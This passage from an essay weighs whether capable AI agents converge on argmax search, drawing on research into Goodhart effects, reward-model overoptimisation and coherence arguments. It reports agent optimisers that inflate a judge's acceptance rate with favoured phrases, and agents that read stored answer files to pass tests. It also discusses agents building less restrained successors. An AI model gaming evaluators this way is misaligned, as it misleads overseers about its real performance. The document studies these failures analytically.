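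The best case for Turner is an agent that accurately predicts how well each search procedure will work. His diamond-making agent correctly expects exhaustive search to go badly. If its predictions about the other procedures are about as accurate, then choosing the procedure it rates highest, a meta-level argmax, is harmless.

An agent could get such accuracy by testing its procedures on real tasks. Suppose each task ends in success or failure, and the agent tries each procedure on n independent tasks. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the chance that any of k measured success rates is off by more than ε is at most

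2k × exp(−2nε²)

To be 99% sure that all its measurements are within 5 percentage points of the true values, the agent needs about 1,660 trials of each procedure when comparing 20 procedures, and about 2,900 when comparing 10,000. So 500 times as many procedures require only 75% more trials of each.

Testing is much worse at catching rare disasters. If a procedure goes catastrophically wrong once in a million uses, 2,900 trials have only a 0.3% chance of revealing it. The measured success rate would still be nearly perfect, because such a rare failure hardly affects it, but the failure matters if it can outweigh all the successes. Success and failure are also bounded outcomes, whereas an agent's errors in scoring the distant consequences of real-world plans have no such limit.

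### When stronger selection gains nothing

A heavy-tailed distribution is one in which the chance of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so extreme values are rare but not negligible. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved what happens when an evaluator's errors are like this. Let a plan's score be its true value plus an independent error, and accept only plans that score above some threshold. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the true values have a sufficiently lighter tail, then as the threshold rises, the average true value of the accepted plans goes back to the average of all plans. Extreme selection is then no better than none. (The proof needs a slightly stronger condition than heavy tails, which the usual examples meet.)

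If the tail of the errors instead shrinks faster than any exponential, as it does for normally distributed errors, and there is no upper limit on how good a plan can be, the average true value of the accepted plans rises without limit.

In the table's example, true values follow a standard normal distribution. The errors do too in the middle column, as in the million-plan example. In the last column, every error is at least 1 and exceeds x with probability 1/x³.

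| Accept plans that score above | Average true value with normal errors | Average true value with heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

With normal errors, a plan that scores 10 most likely has a true value of about 5 and an error of about 5, because getting to 10 through either one alone is far less likely. With the heavy-tailed errors, one plan in a thousand has an error above 10, while about one in 10^23 has a true value above 10. Nearly every plan that scores above 10 therefore has an ordinary true value and a huge error.

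Kwa and colleagues show that staying close to its normal behaviour doesn't protect an agent from this if closeness means a small KL divergence. Suppose an agent would normally carry out some plan with probability one in a million, and the evaluator gives that plan a score of a million. If the agent raises the probability to one in a thousand, its average score goes up by about 1,000. The KL divergence is only about 0.006, roughly the same as between a fair coin and one that lands heads 55% of the time. The agent behaves normally 99.9% of the time and gets its high average from the remaining 0.1%. A quantilizer avoids this problem if q is large, because it caps how much more likely any single plan can become.

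Light tails aren't enough for safety either if the errors depend on the true value. Suppose the evaluator is exactly right about very good and very bad plans, but for mediocre plans, worth between −1 and 1, its errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2. The scores are right on average at every true value. A plan worth more than 10 is still vastly rarer than a mediocre plan that scores above 10, which occurs about once in two million plans. However high the threshold, the accepted plans are almost all mediocre. (Kwa and colleagues, who give this example, put the limit of their average value at 0. It is actually 1, because the plans worth nearly 1 need the smallest errors to get over the threshold.)

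So whether selection backfires depends on where the errors are as well as how big they get. When an agent chooses among search procedures, the worrying case is a procedure that it knows little about and whose results it can't bound.

### Machine translation with a perfect search

Translation software has provided a direct test of argmax over a whole space of options. A neural translation system assigns a probability to every possible translation of a sentence. Engineers normally look for a probable one with beam search, which builds translations word by word and keeps only the few most promising partial translations at each step. Beam search often misses the most probable translation.

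In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) developed an exact search for the most probable translation. Adding a word can only lower a translation's probability, so the search can drop any partial translation that is already less probable than the most probable complete one found so far. They used it to translate 2,169 English sentences into German and scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

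Beam search with ten partial translations scored 30.3, although it missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences. Exact search scored 2.1. The system assigned the highest probability to an empty translation for 51.8% of the sentences, and for almost all sentences of more than 40 tokens.

The system underrated long translations, so exact search chose the shortest, even though no one was trying to fool the system and the search wasn't designed to look for its flaws. This counts against Turner's expectation that an agent will rarely meet its evaluator's flaws if it isn't looking for them, at least for an agent that searches exhaustively. It also supports his view that planners do well partly because they don't search exhaustively.

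Stahlberg and Byrne then tried to correct the evaluation. When they banned translations shorter than a quarter of the original, exact search mostly returned translations only a little longer than that. Dividing each score by the translation's length, which addressed the cause of the problem, worked much better. On the 48% of sentences where they could run this test, exact search improved from 27.2 to 36.4, close to but still no better than the 37.0 of ordinary beam search.

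### A score that rises while quality falls

Later experiments measured what happens as search gets gradually stronger. Developers of language models often train a reward model to predict how much people would like a response, then select responses that it scores highly or train the language model to produce them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, wanted to compare those scores with real quality. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the measure of real quality. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgements, then optimised responses for the smaller models' scores.

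One method was best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n responses and the small reward model picks its favourite. As n grew, the true score first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. The true gain followed the formula

gain = αd − βd², where d = √KL and KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Here α and β are constants that depend on the reward model, and d measures how far selection has moved the responses from what the language model would normally write. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. Since n grows exponentially with KL, reaching the second point can take far more samples than reaching the first. If the best n were 100, the gain would disappear at about five million samples.

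Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to data with up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Bigger reward models and more training data delayed the decline. A penalty for moving away from normal responses, which developers use as a safeguard, worked no better than stopping training early.

They also tried a more capable language model, with 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion. It gained less from optimisation, but its true score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between its true score and the evaluator's score was about the same size. The larger model was therefore a better source of ideas but didn't exploit the evaluator more, which fits Turner's view that the danger comes from the search. However, the difference in capability was small, and neither model could reason about the evaluator.

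The fall can't come from independent normal errors, since with those a higher score always means a higher true value on average. To test whether errors are heavy-tailed, Kwa and colleagues used two other reward models to score tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a language model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, and a search for texts with extreme scores found only modest ones. Kwa and colleagues think the errors in such models depend on true quality instead, because a text with a high error may have features that people dislike. They measured only the scores, not the errors, so this remains a guess.

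*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall for methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. These methods tend to favour long answers, but correcting for length did not stop the fall and may have made it worse. The length correction worked in translation because length was most of the problem there.

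### How much search an evaluator can support

If search helps up to some point and then harms, an agent needs to know where to stop. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, related this point to the amount of evidence behind the evaluator. They found that the true gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons between responses that the reward model has learned from, and K is the KL divergence that the optimisation is allowed. Once K is larger than ln M, more optimisation brings no more real improvement.

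M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and give no information about any others. If the true values are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, the best of 2M responses is on average at most σ√(2 ln 2M) above the mean. No search method can use those comparisons to do better than that. A million comparisons therefore allow only about 1.4 times the gain that a thousand do.

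Aouad and colleagues tested the formula on reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter model as the ground truth. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gain.

Their proofs put the number of options worth choosing among somewhere between about √(2M) and about 2M, if an agent has M comparisons and all of them are relevant. With a million comparisons, that is between 1,400 and two million options. If the same law applied to an agent's choice of search procedures, 50 comparisons of procedures' results would justify choosing among somewhere between 10 and 100 procedures. Most agents will have far less evidence about search procedures than about ordinary actions, so they should also consider far fewer procedures.

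This is only a rough guide, because in the theoretical model every true value comes from the same normal distribution, so there are no rare disasters. An agent that searches too widely in that model wastes effort but doesn't end up with a terrible plan.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can tell in advance where optimisation will turn harmful. Any trained system differs somewhat from what its developers intended, and without a mathematical description of the difference, developers can't tell whether strong optimisation will make it disastrous. Maier et al. conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation.

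Extrapolating the curve sometimes works, as Gao and colleagues' successful prediction shows, but they had the true scores of the first 1,000 samples to work from. An agent planning something it has never done has no such scores, which makes Maier and colleagues' argument hard to answer in its case. The agent could still adopt a limit that doesn't depend on finding the turning point, like a person who considers three plans and then acts on one.

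### Maximising a corrected score

A fixed limit on search is a blunt safeguard, because it also excludes good options. An agent could instead search widely and correct for its own unreliability. Suppose that for each procedure m it knows a limit b(m) on how far off its estimate might be, and that it picks the procedure with the highest Q(m) − b(m). Then for every other procedure m,

v(pick) ≥ Q(pick) − b(pick) ≥ Q(m) − b(m) ≥ v(m) − 2b(m)

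With this approach, which statisticians call pessimism, the agent's loss relative to m depends only on the uncertainty about m, whereas the bound in the earlier proof depended on the largest error anywhere. Suppose the agent expects 500 diamonds from a familiar procedure, give or take 10, and a billion from an exhaustive search, give or take two billion. The corrected scores are 490 and minus one billion, so the agent, still using argmax, chooses the familiar procedure.

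Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, built a version for language models. They first analysed ordinary best-of-N sampling with an imperfect reward model. Its loss, compared with an ideal choice of responses, has two parts. One shrinks as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The other grows as

√(N × ε²)

where ε² is the reward model's average squared error on ordinary responses. Best-of-N makes each response at most N times as likely as before, so it can raise the average squared error by a factor of N at most. If quality runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, this part of the bound is 0.1 for 100 samples and 1, the whole scale, for 10,000. Huang and colleagues proved that in some cases the loss really does grow at about this rate.

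Their alternative maximises the average score minus a penalty for making unusual responses too likely. In the notation used for quantilizers, where p(x) is the base probability and r(x) the probability after selection, the solution is

r(x)/p(x) = max(0, (s(x) − λ)/β)

where s(x) is the score, β sets the strength of the penalty, and λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The ratio rises in a straight line with the score, whereas under softmax it rises exponentially. If scores run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, no response becomes more than about eleven times as likely. Taking more samples never pushes performance below a guaranteed level.

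They tried both methods on school mathematics problems, with 8,192 samples per problem. The pessimistic method mostly helped when the reward model was poor. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-N lowered a small language model's accuracy by 5.6% compared with not selecting, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%, which is within the margin of error. With the two strongest reward models, both methods raised accuracy by 12% to 13%, and best-of-N was very slightly ahead.

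This working example of an argmax that allows for its evaluator's flaws counts against the view that maximising always brings the original problem back. But the penalty has to be about the right size, and the ideal size depends on how inaccurate the reward model is, which is usually unknown. In the reported comparison, Huang and colleagues used the value of β that worked best, which they could identify because school mathematics problems have known answers. The language model did none of this reflection itself, and an agent that chose its own β using its flawed evaluator could easily set the penalty too low.

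Scores in this method also have an upper limit. Without one, a single plan with an astronomical score, like the one in Turner's example, could overcome any fixed penalty.

### Agents that choose their own methods

The closest tests of the meta-level claim come from AI systems that improve how other AI systems work. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several months of running such systems on contract review, legal compliance and code quality. One language model repeatedly rewrote an agent's instructions, and a second judged the agent's work. The system kept the instructions that scored best, so in effect it was choosing among procedures by their estimated results.

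In one case, the share of the agent's explanations that the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0% because new instructions told the agent to use phrases that the judge tended to accept. The agent was no better at finding defects. In another case, agents with access to stored files found the expected answers and passed all 47 tests, compared with 68.1% without that access.

The same thing happened when the system tried to improve the judge. It compared sets of judging instructions by how close the resulting ratings came to reference ratings on a five-point scale. One candidate had lost its whole scoring guide, so the judge returned no usable ratings, and the software filled in a 3 every time. Because 3 was close to the average human rating, the typical error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the broken instructions, which a person noticed later. A flaw in how the system measured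 evaluators had led it to choose a bad one.

After further tuning, the judge's ratings exactly matched the reference ratings on 80% of a sample of 15 code directories, but on only 51.9% of all 54. If the 15 were among the 54, the judge matched the reference on just 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Some of this drop may be due to the reference ratings, because a model supplied them for 39 of the directories and people for only 15.

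Wahi also had another model, the Teacher, review each proposed change. This is something like reflective self-protection, but the Teacher was the same kind of model as the judge and likely to be lenient in the same ways. In about 50 rounds of improvement, the system's fixed checks blocked or reversed 13 changes. The Teacher had approved six of these, which then made the agent worse, in one case cutting its pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The system caught these six by running the agent again and measuring the result.

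Tests on fresh cases also showed that some improvements were real. In the largest test, the system improved the agent's pass rate by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 cases it could learn from, and by 10.5 points on 19 it had never seen. These are one practitioner's observations, mostly from single runs with one family of models. They show that choosing among procedures can reproduce the original errors, but not how often this happens.

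Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, compared three methods for improving an agent that carries out tasks on a computer. They optimized the agent with each method on one set of tasks, then tested it on a larger set that included new ones. Before optimization, the agent solved 62.5% of the first set and 56.8% of the larger one. After optimization with GEPA, a method that rewrites the agent's instructions, it solved 70.8% of the first set but only 54.5% of the larger one, slightly less than before.

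The other two methods beat the unimproved agent on both sets. One, developed by the company that ran the study, rejects any change that makes the agent fail at something it could already do. Its agent scored 79.2% and 72.7%. The other has no such rule, but the change it selected was a general repair to how the agent handles commands. Its agent scored 66.6% and 68.2%. So a rule against losing existing abilities can help, but an improvement can carry over to new tasks without one.

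The samples are small. The percentages are consistent with two attempts per task on a first set of 12 tasks and a larger set of 22. If so, GEPA fell short on the larger set by one attempt out of 44. GEPA's instructions are better evidence of what went wrong. They had grown from 5 lines to 103 and included details of particular tasks in the first set.

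## Whether coherence forces an agent to consider every option

The convergence claim starts with coherence. If an agent's preferences conflict, someone can offer it a series of trades that it is glad to make one by one and that leave it worse off overall. The argument has three steps:

1. An agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is open to sure losses of this kind.
2. Capable agents get rid of sure losses.
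3. So capable agents act as expected-utility maximisers.

Even if all three hold, the argument still has to get from consistent choices to wide search before it counts against Turner.

### Paying to go round in a circle

Yudkowsky's version of the argument, in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, describes someone who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, and who will pay $50 for a taxi to the city she prefers. If she starts in Berkeley, she is back there after three rides with $150 less, and she may be ready to set off again.

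Philosophers call this a money pump. Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* adds the condition that the victim pays for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance which choices it would face. Without that condition, the victim might lose money through ignorance, as anyone could.

The taxi example rules out circular preferences, but an agent can avoid circles and still not maximise expected utility. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s what else it takes. Their theorem is about lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. An agent's preferences match a ranking by expected utility if and only if they meet four conditions:

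- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it still prefers X when both come mixed with the same chance of some third lottery Z.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture is worse.

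When all four hold, there is a function u that gives each outcome ω a number, such that the agent likes lottery L at least as much as lottery M exactly when

Σ L(ω) u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω) u(ω)

The choice of zero and unit for u is free, as with a temperature scale, but nothing else about it is.

Independence is the condition people are best known for breaking. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but most prefer a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million. No assignment of utilities makes both choices maximize expected utility. If we set u($0) = 0, the first choice requires u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m). The second requires 0.09 × u($5m) > 0.1 × u($1m), and multiplying both sides by ten gives the opposite inequality.

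Yudkowsky turns this into a money pump. A switch determines which of the two long-shot gambles you will play, and it starts on the 10% chance of $1 million. You pay a penny to change it. Then a ten-sided die gives you a one in ten chance of staying in the game. If you stay in, you are choosing between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, so you pay another penny to change the switch back, and you have spent two cents to return it to where it started.

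### What Yudkowsky claims

Yudkowsky doesn't expect any real agent to be perfectly coherent, because that would take too much computation. A mathematician might give a theorem a low probability and later give a higher one to "the theorem and this lemma are both true", because the lemma suggested a proof. This is incoherent, since two statements can't be more probable together than either is alone. But nobody can check all their beliefs against one another for inconsistencies like this.

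He claims that a capable agent will appear coherent to people, because they won't be able to name a large inconsistency in advance. Any they could predict would be simple enough for the agent to find too, and wasteful enough to be worth fixing. The agent might correct it after noticing that it has spent $150 to end up where it started, or its programmers could, or a training process that rewards better results. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, makes a similar argument from competition, and adds that the main method for training AI agents explicitly builds in an objective by scoring their actions with a numerical reward.

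Yudkowsky lists several ways his claim could fail. Some inconsistencies may cause the agent no loss, so it has no reason to remove them. There may be an undiscovered theory of choice that is better than expected utility. And a system might become powerful by running fixed algorithms on a lot of hardware, with no opportunity to improve itself. He thinks no safe design should depend on an advanced agent being coherent.

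### Does the passenger mind?

Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, argued that coherence doesn't imply the pursuit of goals, because we can always invent a score afterwards that fits the behaviour. The taxi passenger may simply enjoy being driven around the Bay Area, in which case $150 is the price of a tour. To call the money wasted, we have to assume that she cares about where she ends up and how much money she has left, and coherence alone doesn't supply that assumption. Richard Ngo, in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), concluded that Shah was broadly right, although he thought the issue was more complicated than Shah had made it. (Ngo later lost confidence in the definitions he had used but stood by the general point.)

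Defenders reply that agents do have particular preferences. In an essay for AI Impacts, Katja Grace argued that coherence constrains behaviour when combined with what an agent actually wants and believes. If the passenger is indifferent to taxi rides, we can't show that her choices are coherent by assuming she likes them.

John Wentworth (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, studies a setting where this is easy to see. The world moves from state to state, each action has one definite result, and the agent values only the state at some final time. Suppose the states are the three cities, the agent can reach any of them before the deadline, and it always stays where it is. Staying in Berkeley is the best choice only if Berkeley is at least as good as the other two. The same goes for San Francisco and San Jose, so the three must be equally good. An agent that cares at all which city it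 ends up in therefore makes a mistake from at least one starting point. Shah's construction avoids this result only by valuing the route.

Yudkowsky has also answered the objection directly, arguing that training that grades later outcomes will penalize an agent for going in circles, so a preference for doing so wouldn't survive. Another participant in that discussion pointed out that this is a forecast about how developers will train AI. The forecast may well be good, but then the conclusion that the agent cares about outcomes depends on it.

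In the dispute with Turner, that premise needs little defence, because his agent wants diamonds, which are an outcome, and would mind losing them. Shah's objection matters more to people who want to predict what an unknown AI will care about.

### The egg and the wedding album

The philosopher Elliott Thornley challenged the first step of the argument in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He examined the results that people cite for it and found none that states it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't mention losses. The theorems about sure losses from betting constrain an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. The complete class theorem does connect avoiding dominated policies with maximising expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

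Thornley thinks a capable agent doesn't need to satisfy the completeness condition. Suppose you can have either a Fabergé egg or your long-lost wedding album, and you don't prefer either. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer it. It probably wouldn't, so you have what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

A money pump can exploit agents with gaps in their preferences. Say you own the egg, and someone offers you the album for it. You don't prefer the egg to the album, so you might accept. He then offers you the egg back for the album and a dollar. An extra dollar doesn't make you prefer the album to the egg, so you might accept again. You would then have the egg you started with and one dollar less.

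But your preferences never forced you to make either trade. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing anything you like less than an option you have already turned down. You gave up the egg, so you refuse "the egg minus a dollar" and keep the album, which is fine with you.

He also shows that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive and it can see which choices are coming. Suppose that after turning down A, the agent faces B and C, and the policy rules out B because B is worse than A. This would go against the agent's preferences only if C were worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, and an agent that looked ahead wouldn't have turned down A to choose between two worse options.

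Gustafsson gives money pumps for all four conditions, but those for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness. If the money pump for completeness fails, an agent with gaps in its preferences can resist the others too. Seamus Bradley also defends the rationality of such gaps in *Pick the sugar*, arguing that a traveller who can't compare a scuba holiday with a safari can still choose rationally over time.

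Wentworth and David Lorell have argued that incomplete preferences lead agents into dominated strategies, and that such agents will tend to make commitments that complete their preferences. Thornley replied that they had considered only a short-sighted rule, under which the agent compares each offer with what it currently holds. Sami Petersen then proposed a more general rule in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. At each point, the agent picks any acceptable plan that wasn't strictly worse, at an earlier point, than another plan it now finds acceptable. Petersen proved that an agent using this rule with backward induction avoids sure losses and doesn't pass up sure gains, even under uncertainty.

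The gaps in an agent's preferences might still close in practice. Once you have swapped the egg for the album, you turn down the egg minus a dollar, just as you would if you preferred the album. Petersen replies with the example of a mule that can't compare hay with water. After it sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could have chosen either at the start. He also considers agents that don't know which options are coming. None of their gaps close unless new options appear, and even then the number of options that the agent can't compare with one another permanently limits how complete its preferences can become. A critic answered that Petersen had only moved the effect to the beginning, because the agent picks a plan arbitrarily and from then on acts like one with complete preferences.

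Other philosophers share Thornley's doubts. Adam Bales has argued that an agent's avoiding exploitation does not show that it maximises expected utility. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) assumes that agents maximise expected utility but calls this a substantive assumption and is sceptical of the sure-loss argument for it.

Thornley and Petersen have the stronger case here, in the narrow sense that an agent can have gaps in its preferences and still avoid sure losses. This doesn't help Turner much. Suppose an agent scores each plan separately for diamonds and for rubies, and prefers one plan to another only if it does at least as well on both counts and better on one. Its usual plan scores 10 and 10. The agent still prefers an adversarial plan that inflates both scores to all the others. It no longer has to choose a plan that scores a billion for diamonds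 and zero for rubies, but it may, because it doesn't prefer its usual plan to that one. An agent with gaps can also consider just as many plans as an agent without them.

### Options that never came up

Suppose the coherence argument succeeds completely, so that every capable agent has complete preferences and ranks lotteries by expected utility. The agent would then have a ranking of all possible plans, but it could have this ranking without considering every plan, because a short rule can rank infinitely many things. Anyone who prefers more diamonds to fewer can compare 7,203 with 7,204 without having thought about either number before. Completeness requires the agent to be able to compare any two options that come up, but doesn't require it to think of them itself.

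Suppose an agent considers three plans, correctly expects them to yield 30, 50 and 80 diamonds, and picks the third. A fourth plan, which it never thought of, would have yielded 200. No series of trades among the first three plans can exploit this agent, because it ranks them consistently. Overlooking a better plan is a different kind of failure from ranking plans inconsistently.

A defender of the coherence argument could object that the failures aren't so different. Thornley defines one strategy as dominating another if it is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. If the fourth plan has no extra drawbacks, it dominates the third. An agent that never pursued a dominated strategy would then have to find every plan like the fourth, so coherence would require exhaustive search.

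This reading makes the second step of the argument unbelievable. No agent with finite computing power avoids every strategy that is dominated by one it hasn't thought of. Yudkowsky's own version covers only alternatives that take little computation to find, and Thornley blames losses caused by missing knowledge or limited reasoning on those limits rather than on the agent's preferences. A driver who takes the fastest route she knows can be coherent even if there is a shortcut she has never heard of.

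Formal models obscure this question because the modeller has already listed the options. Tarsney represents a choice as a finite tree of decisions and chance events, and his agent adopts a strategy whose expected utility is at least as high as that of any other strategy in the tree. The agent maximises expected utility if the tree contains only the three plans the agent thought of, but almost certainly doesn't if the tree contains every sequence of movements the agent could make. The four conditions don't determine which tree to draw.

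Levine sees the assumption of unlimited computing power as a serious drawback of the classical picture. One alternative he describes is logical induction, a method for assigning something like probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats the probabilities as prices, and requires that no trader who runs in a reasonable time and risks a limited amount can make unlimited profits from them. A logical inductor can still lose some bets. This standard is close to Yudkowsky's restriction to alternatives that take little computation, and it shows that an agent can meet a precise standard of coherence without doing most of the searching.

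Coherence also doesn't protect an agent against adversarial inputs. In Turner's parable, Evaluation-child gives every plan a number and always takes the highest. His preferences over plans are complete and transitive, so no one can exploit him with a cycle of trades. Yet he scribbles on a blackboard, because he ranks that plan highest. An agent that considers only three plans can be just as coherent without fooling itself in this way.

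### Good's theorem

A better argument for looking at more plans doesn't rely on money pumps. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to lose by looking at free information before it decides. Turner's agent refuses to examine some plans, which looks irrational if examining them is free.

The proof is the earlier argument for the value of a computation, with an observation in place of a thought. After looking, the agent can still take the action it would have chosen without looking, and its new probabilities average out to its old ones. So on average it does at least as well as if it had not looked, and strictly better if looking has any chance of leading it to a better action.

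For example, suppose an agent has a familiar plan that yields 100 diamonds and a strange plan that yields 300 with probability 0.2 and none otherwise. The strange plan yields only 60 on average. But if the agent can find out what the strange plan would yield before choosing, without giving up any diamonds, it expects 0.2 × 300 + 0.8 × 100 = 140 diamonds.

Examining an option can help the agent even when the examination is unreliable. In the earlier example of the familiar and the new process, a rough calculation that was right only 80% of the time still raised the agent's expected value. A flawed evaluator is therefore not a reason to refuse to examine an option, provided the agent knows how flawed the evaluator is and allows for this.

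People whose preferences violate independence do have a reason to refuse free information. The gambler with the two pennies wants the 9% chance of $5 million, but he knows that he will switch back if he sees a favourable first die, so by his present preferences he is better off not seeing it. A defender of coherence can therefore treat such a refusal as a sign of incoherent preferences, and argue that Turner's agent should correct its preferences and accept the information.

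### When looking isn't free or safe

Good's agent trusts its future self to use new evidence well, because that self will have the same utilities and will update by Bayes' rule. Turner's agent expects that considering some plans would leave it with a future self it couldn't trust in this way.

Suppose the strange plan is so persuasive that it passes examination 80% of the time even when it is worthless, and always passes when it is good. It then passes with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.84. A plan that passes is worth only 0.2 × 300 ÷ 0.84, or about 71 diamonds. An agent that remembers this will ignore the result and stick to the familiar plan, so looking neither helps nor harms it. But an agent that believes whatever the examination shows will adopt the plan whenever it passes, and will expect

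0.2 × 300 + 0.16 × 100 = 76 diamonds

If the agent knows beforehand that it will be this trusting, it maximises expected utility by refusing to look and keeping its 100, as in the earlier example of the stranger's proposal.

Refusing to look at the persuasive plan does expose the agent to a new kind of exploitation. Someone who has the plan could threaten to show it, charge up to 24 diamonds to keep it hidden, and return the next day with another plan. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, a capable agent will notice such losses and try to remove them. The obvious remedy is to learn to discount persuasive plans, which would make the threat worthless. An agent that protects itself only by refusing to look therefore has a reason to improve its judgement, but once it has learned to discount the plan, it gains nothing by examining it.

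Examining an option can also change what the agent wants. The proof assumes that the agent's utilities stay the same, but a simulated superintelligence might turn an agent that wants diamonds into one that wants something else. In the case of the reliable examination, the agent's expectation rose from 100 diamonds to 140. If the examination also has a probability p of converting the agent, so that it makes no diamonds, the agent expects 140 × (1 − p) and should refuse only if p is above 29%. If the examination would raise the expectation by only one diamond, a 1% risk would be enough to justify refusing. Turner's agent therefore has a strong reason to avoid a line of thought that is dangerous and unpromising, but a weaker one when the possible gain is large.

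Considering more plans also takes time. In the earlier example with normally distributed values and errors, going from a thousand plans to a million raised the true value of the chosen plan from 2.29 to 3.44. That is a gain of about a millionth of a unit for each extra plan, so the wider search would be a waste if the time spent on each one lost the agent even slightly more value than that.

Good's theorem is about observations of the world, so it doesn't strictly apply to thinking. His ideal agent already knows everything that follows from its beliefs, including each plan's expected value, so it has no need to examine plans. A limited agent does, but it can't assume that its estimates after thinking will on average equal its current ones, which the proof requires.

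The theorem still rightly puts the burden of proof on an agent that refuses to examine a plan. The agent needs a reason, such as the time or computation required, the risk of being changed, or a known weakness in how it will react. The fact that its evaluator makes mistakes isn't enough to justify refusing.

### Are language models becoming maximisers?

Three studies have tested related claims on language models that newer models have since surpassed. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of described outcomes and fitted a utility to each outcome. More capable models made choices that contained fewer cycles and fitted the utilities better. They also valued lotteries closer to the average value of their outcomes, and in open-ended questions they more often chose the outcome with the highest fitted utility.

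This is good evidence for Yudkowsky's prediction that optimisation makes agents look more coherent, although no one deliberately trained the models to have consistent preferences of this kind. It has little bearing on how agents search for options, because the experimenters supplied both options in each pair. A model could be perfectly consistent without ever thinking of a third.

*The Hot Mess of AI*, by Alexander Hägele and colleagues in 2026, measured consistency differently, by running models repeatedly on the same tasks and splitting their errors into bias, which is the same every time, and variance, which changes from run to run. It defined incoherence as the share of error due to variance. Incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models were more coherent on easy tasks but not reliably so on hard ones, and in some settings they were less coherent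 than smaller models.

The two findings are compatible, since a model can have stable preferences between simple descriptions and still behave erratically in a long task. But the convergence claim requires capable agents to behave like maximisers in long, hard tasks, so Hägele and colleagues' result counts against it more than the result on paired choices supports it. Variance doesn't measure search either, because a model can compare many plans and still be erratic, or follow a single habit steadily.

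The closest example of runaway maximising comes from the BioBlue tests of 2025. Language models managed simple simulated systems over many steps, for example by keeping a quantity near a target or balancing several goals with diminishing returns. They often did this well for a while, then drifted into increasing one quantity without limit, even though they had seemed to understand the task.

A model that was supposed to hold a quantity at a target increased it instead and did worse at the task. This looks like maximisation, but coherence with the assigned goal would have prevented it. The model could also have produced the same pattern by repeating its earlier actions, without comparing any plans. To test whether capable models search more widely, an experimenter would have to let them decide how many plans to examine, include some plans that they would misjudge, and count how many they examine.

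## Self-modification and the building of successors

An agent that considers three plans today might consider a billion next year if it can rewrite its own code or build other agents to work for it. According to the convergence claim, it will expand its search in one of these ways, because a stronger optimiser gets more of whatever the agent wants. The agent will therefore stay restrained only if it keeps choosing to.

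Alignment theorists call a property reflectively consistent if an agent that has it would approve of a successor that also has it, and reflectively stable if the agent would approve only of successors that have it. A successor can be the same agent after a modification. Wanting paperclips and nothing else is reflectively stable, because an agent with that goal expects fewer paperclips from a successor that wants something else.

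The paperclip example assumes that the agent judges successors by its own present values:

value of a successor = Σ P(outcome | successor) × U_now(outcome)

Turner's diamond-making agent might expect 500 diamonds from a successor that wants diamonds and 3 from one that wants rubies. It builds the first because it judges successors by how many diamonds it expects from them. If it instead judged each successor by the score the successor would give itself, it would prefer one whose evaluator returns INT_MAX for everything. An agent that only wants a high score has a reason to change its evaluator in this way.

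Judging successors by present values protects the agent's goal, but not its way of pursuing the goal. The agent would approve a successor that wants diamonds just as much and searches a billion times as many plans, if it expects that successor to produce more diamonds. Turner's agent can therefore keep valuing diamonds while giving up its restraint in searching for plans.

### Satisficers that become maximisers

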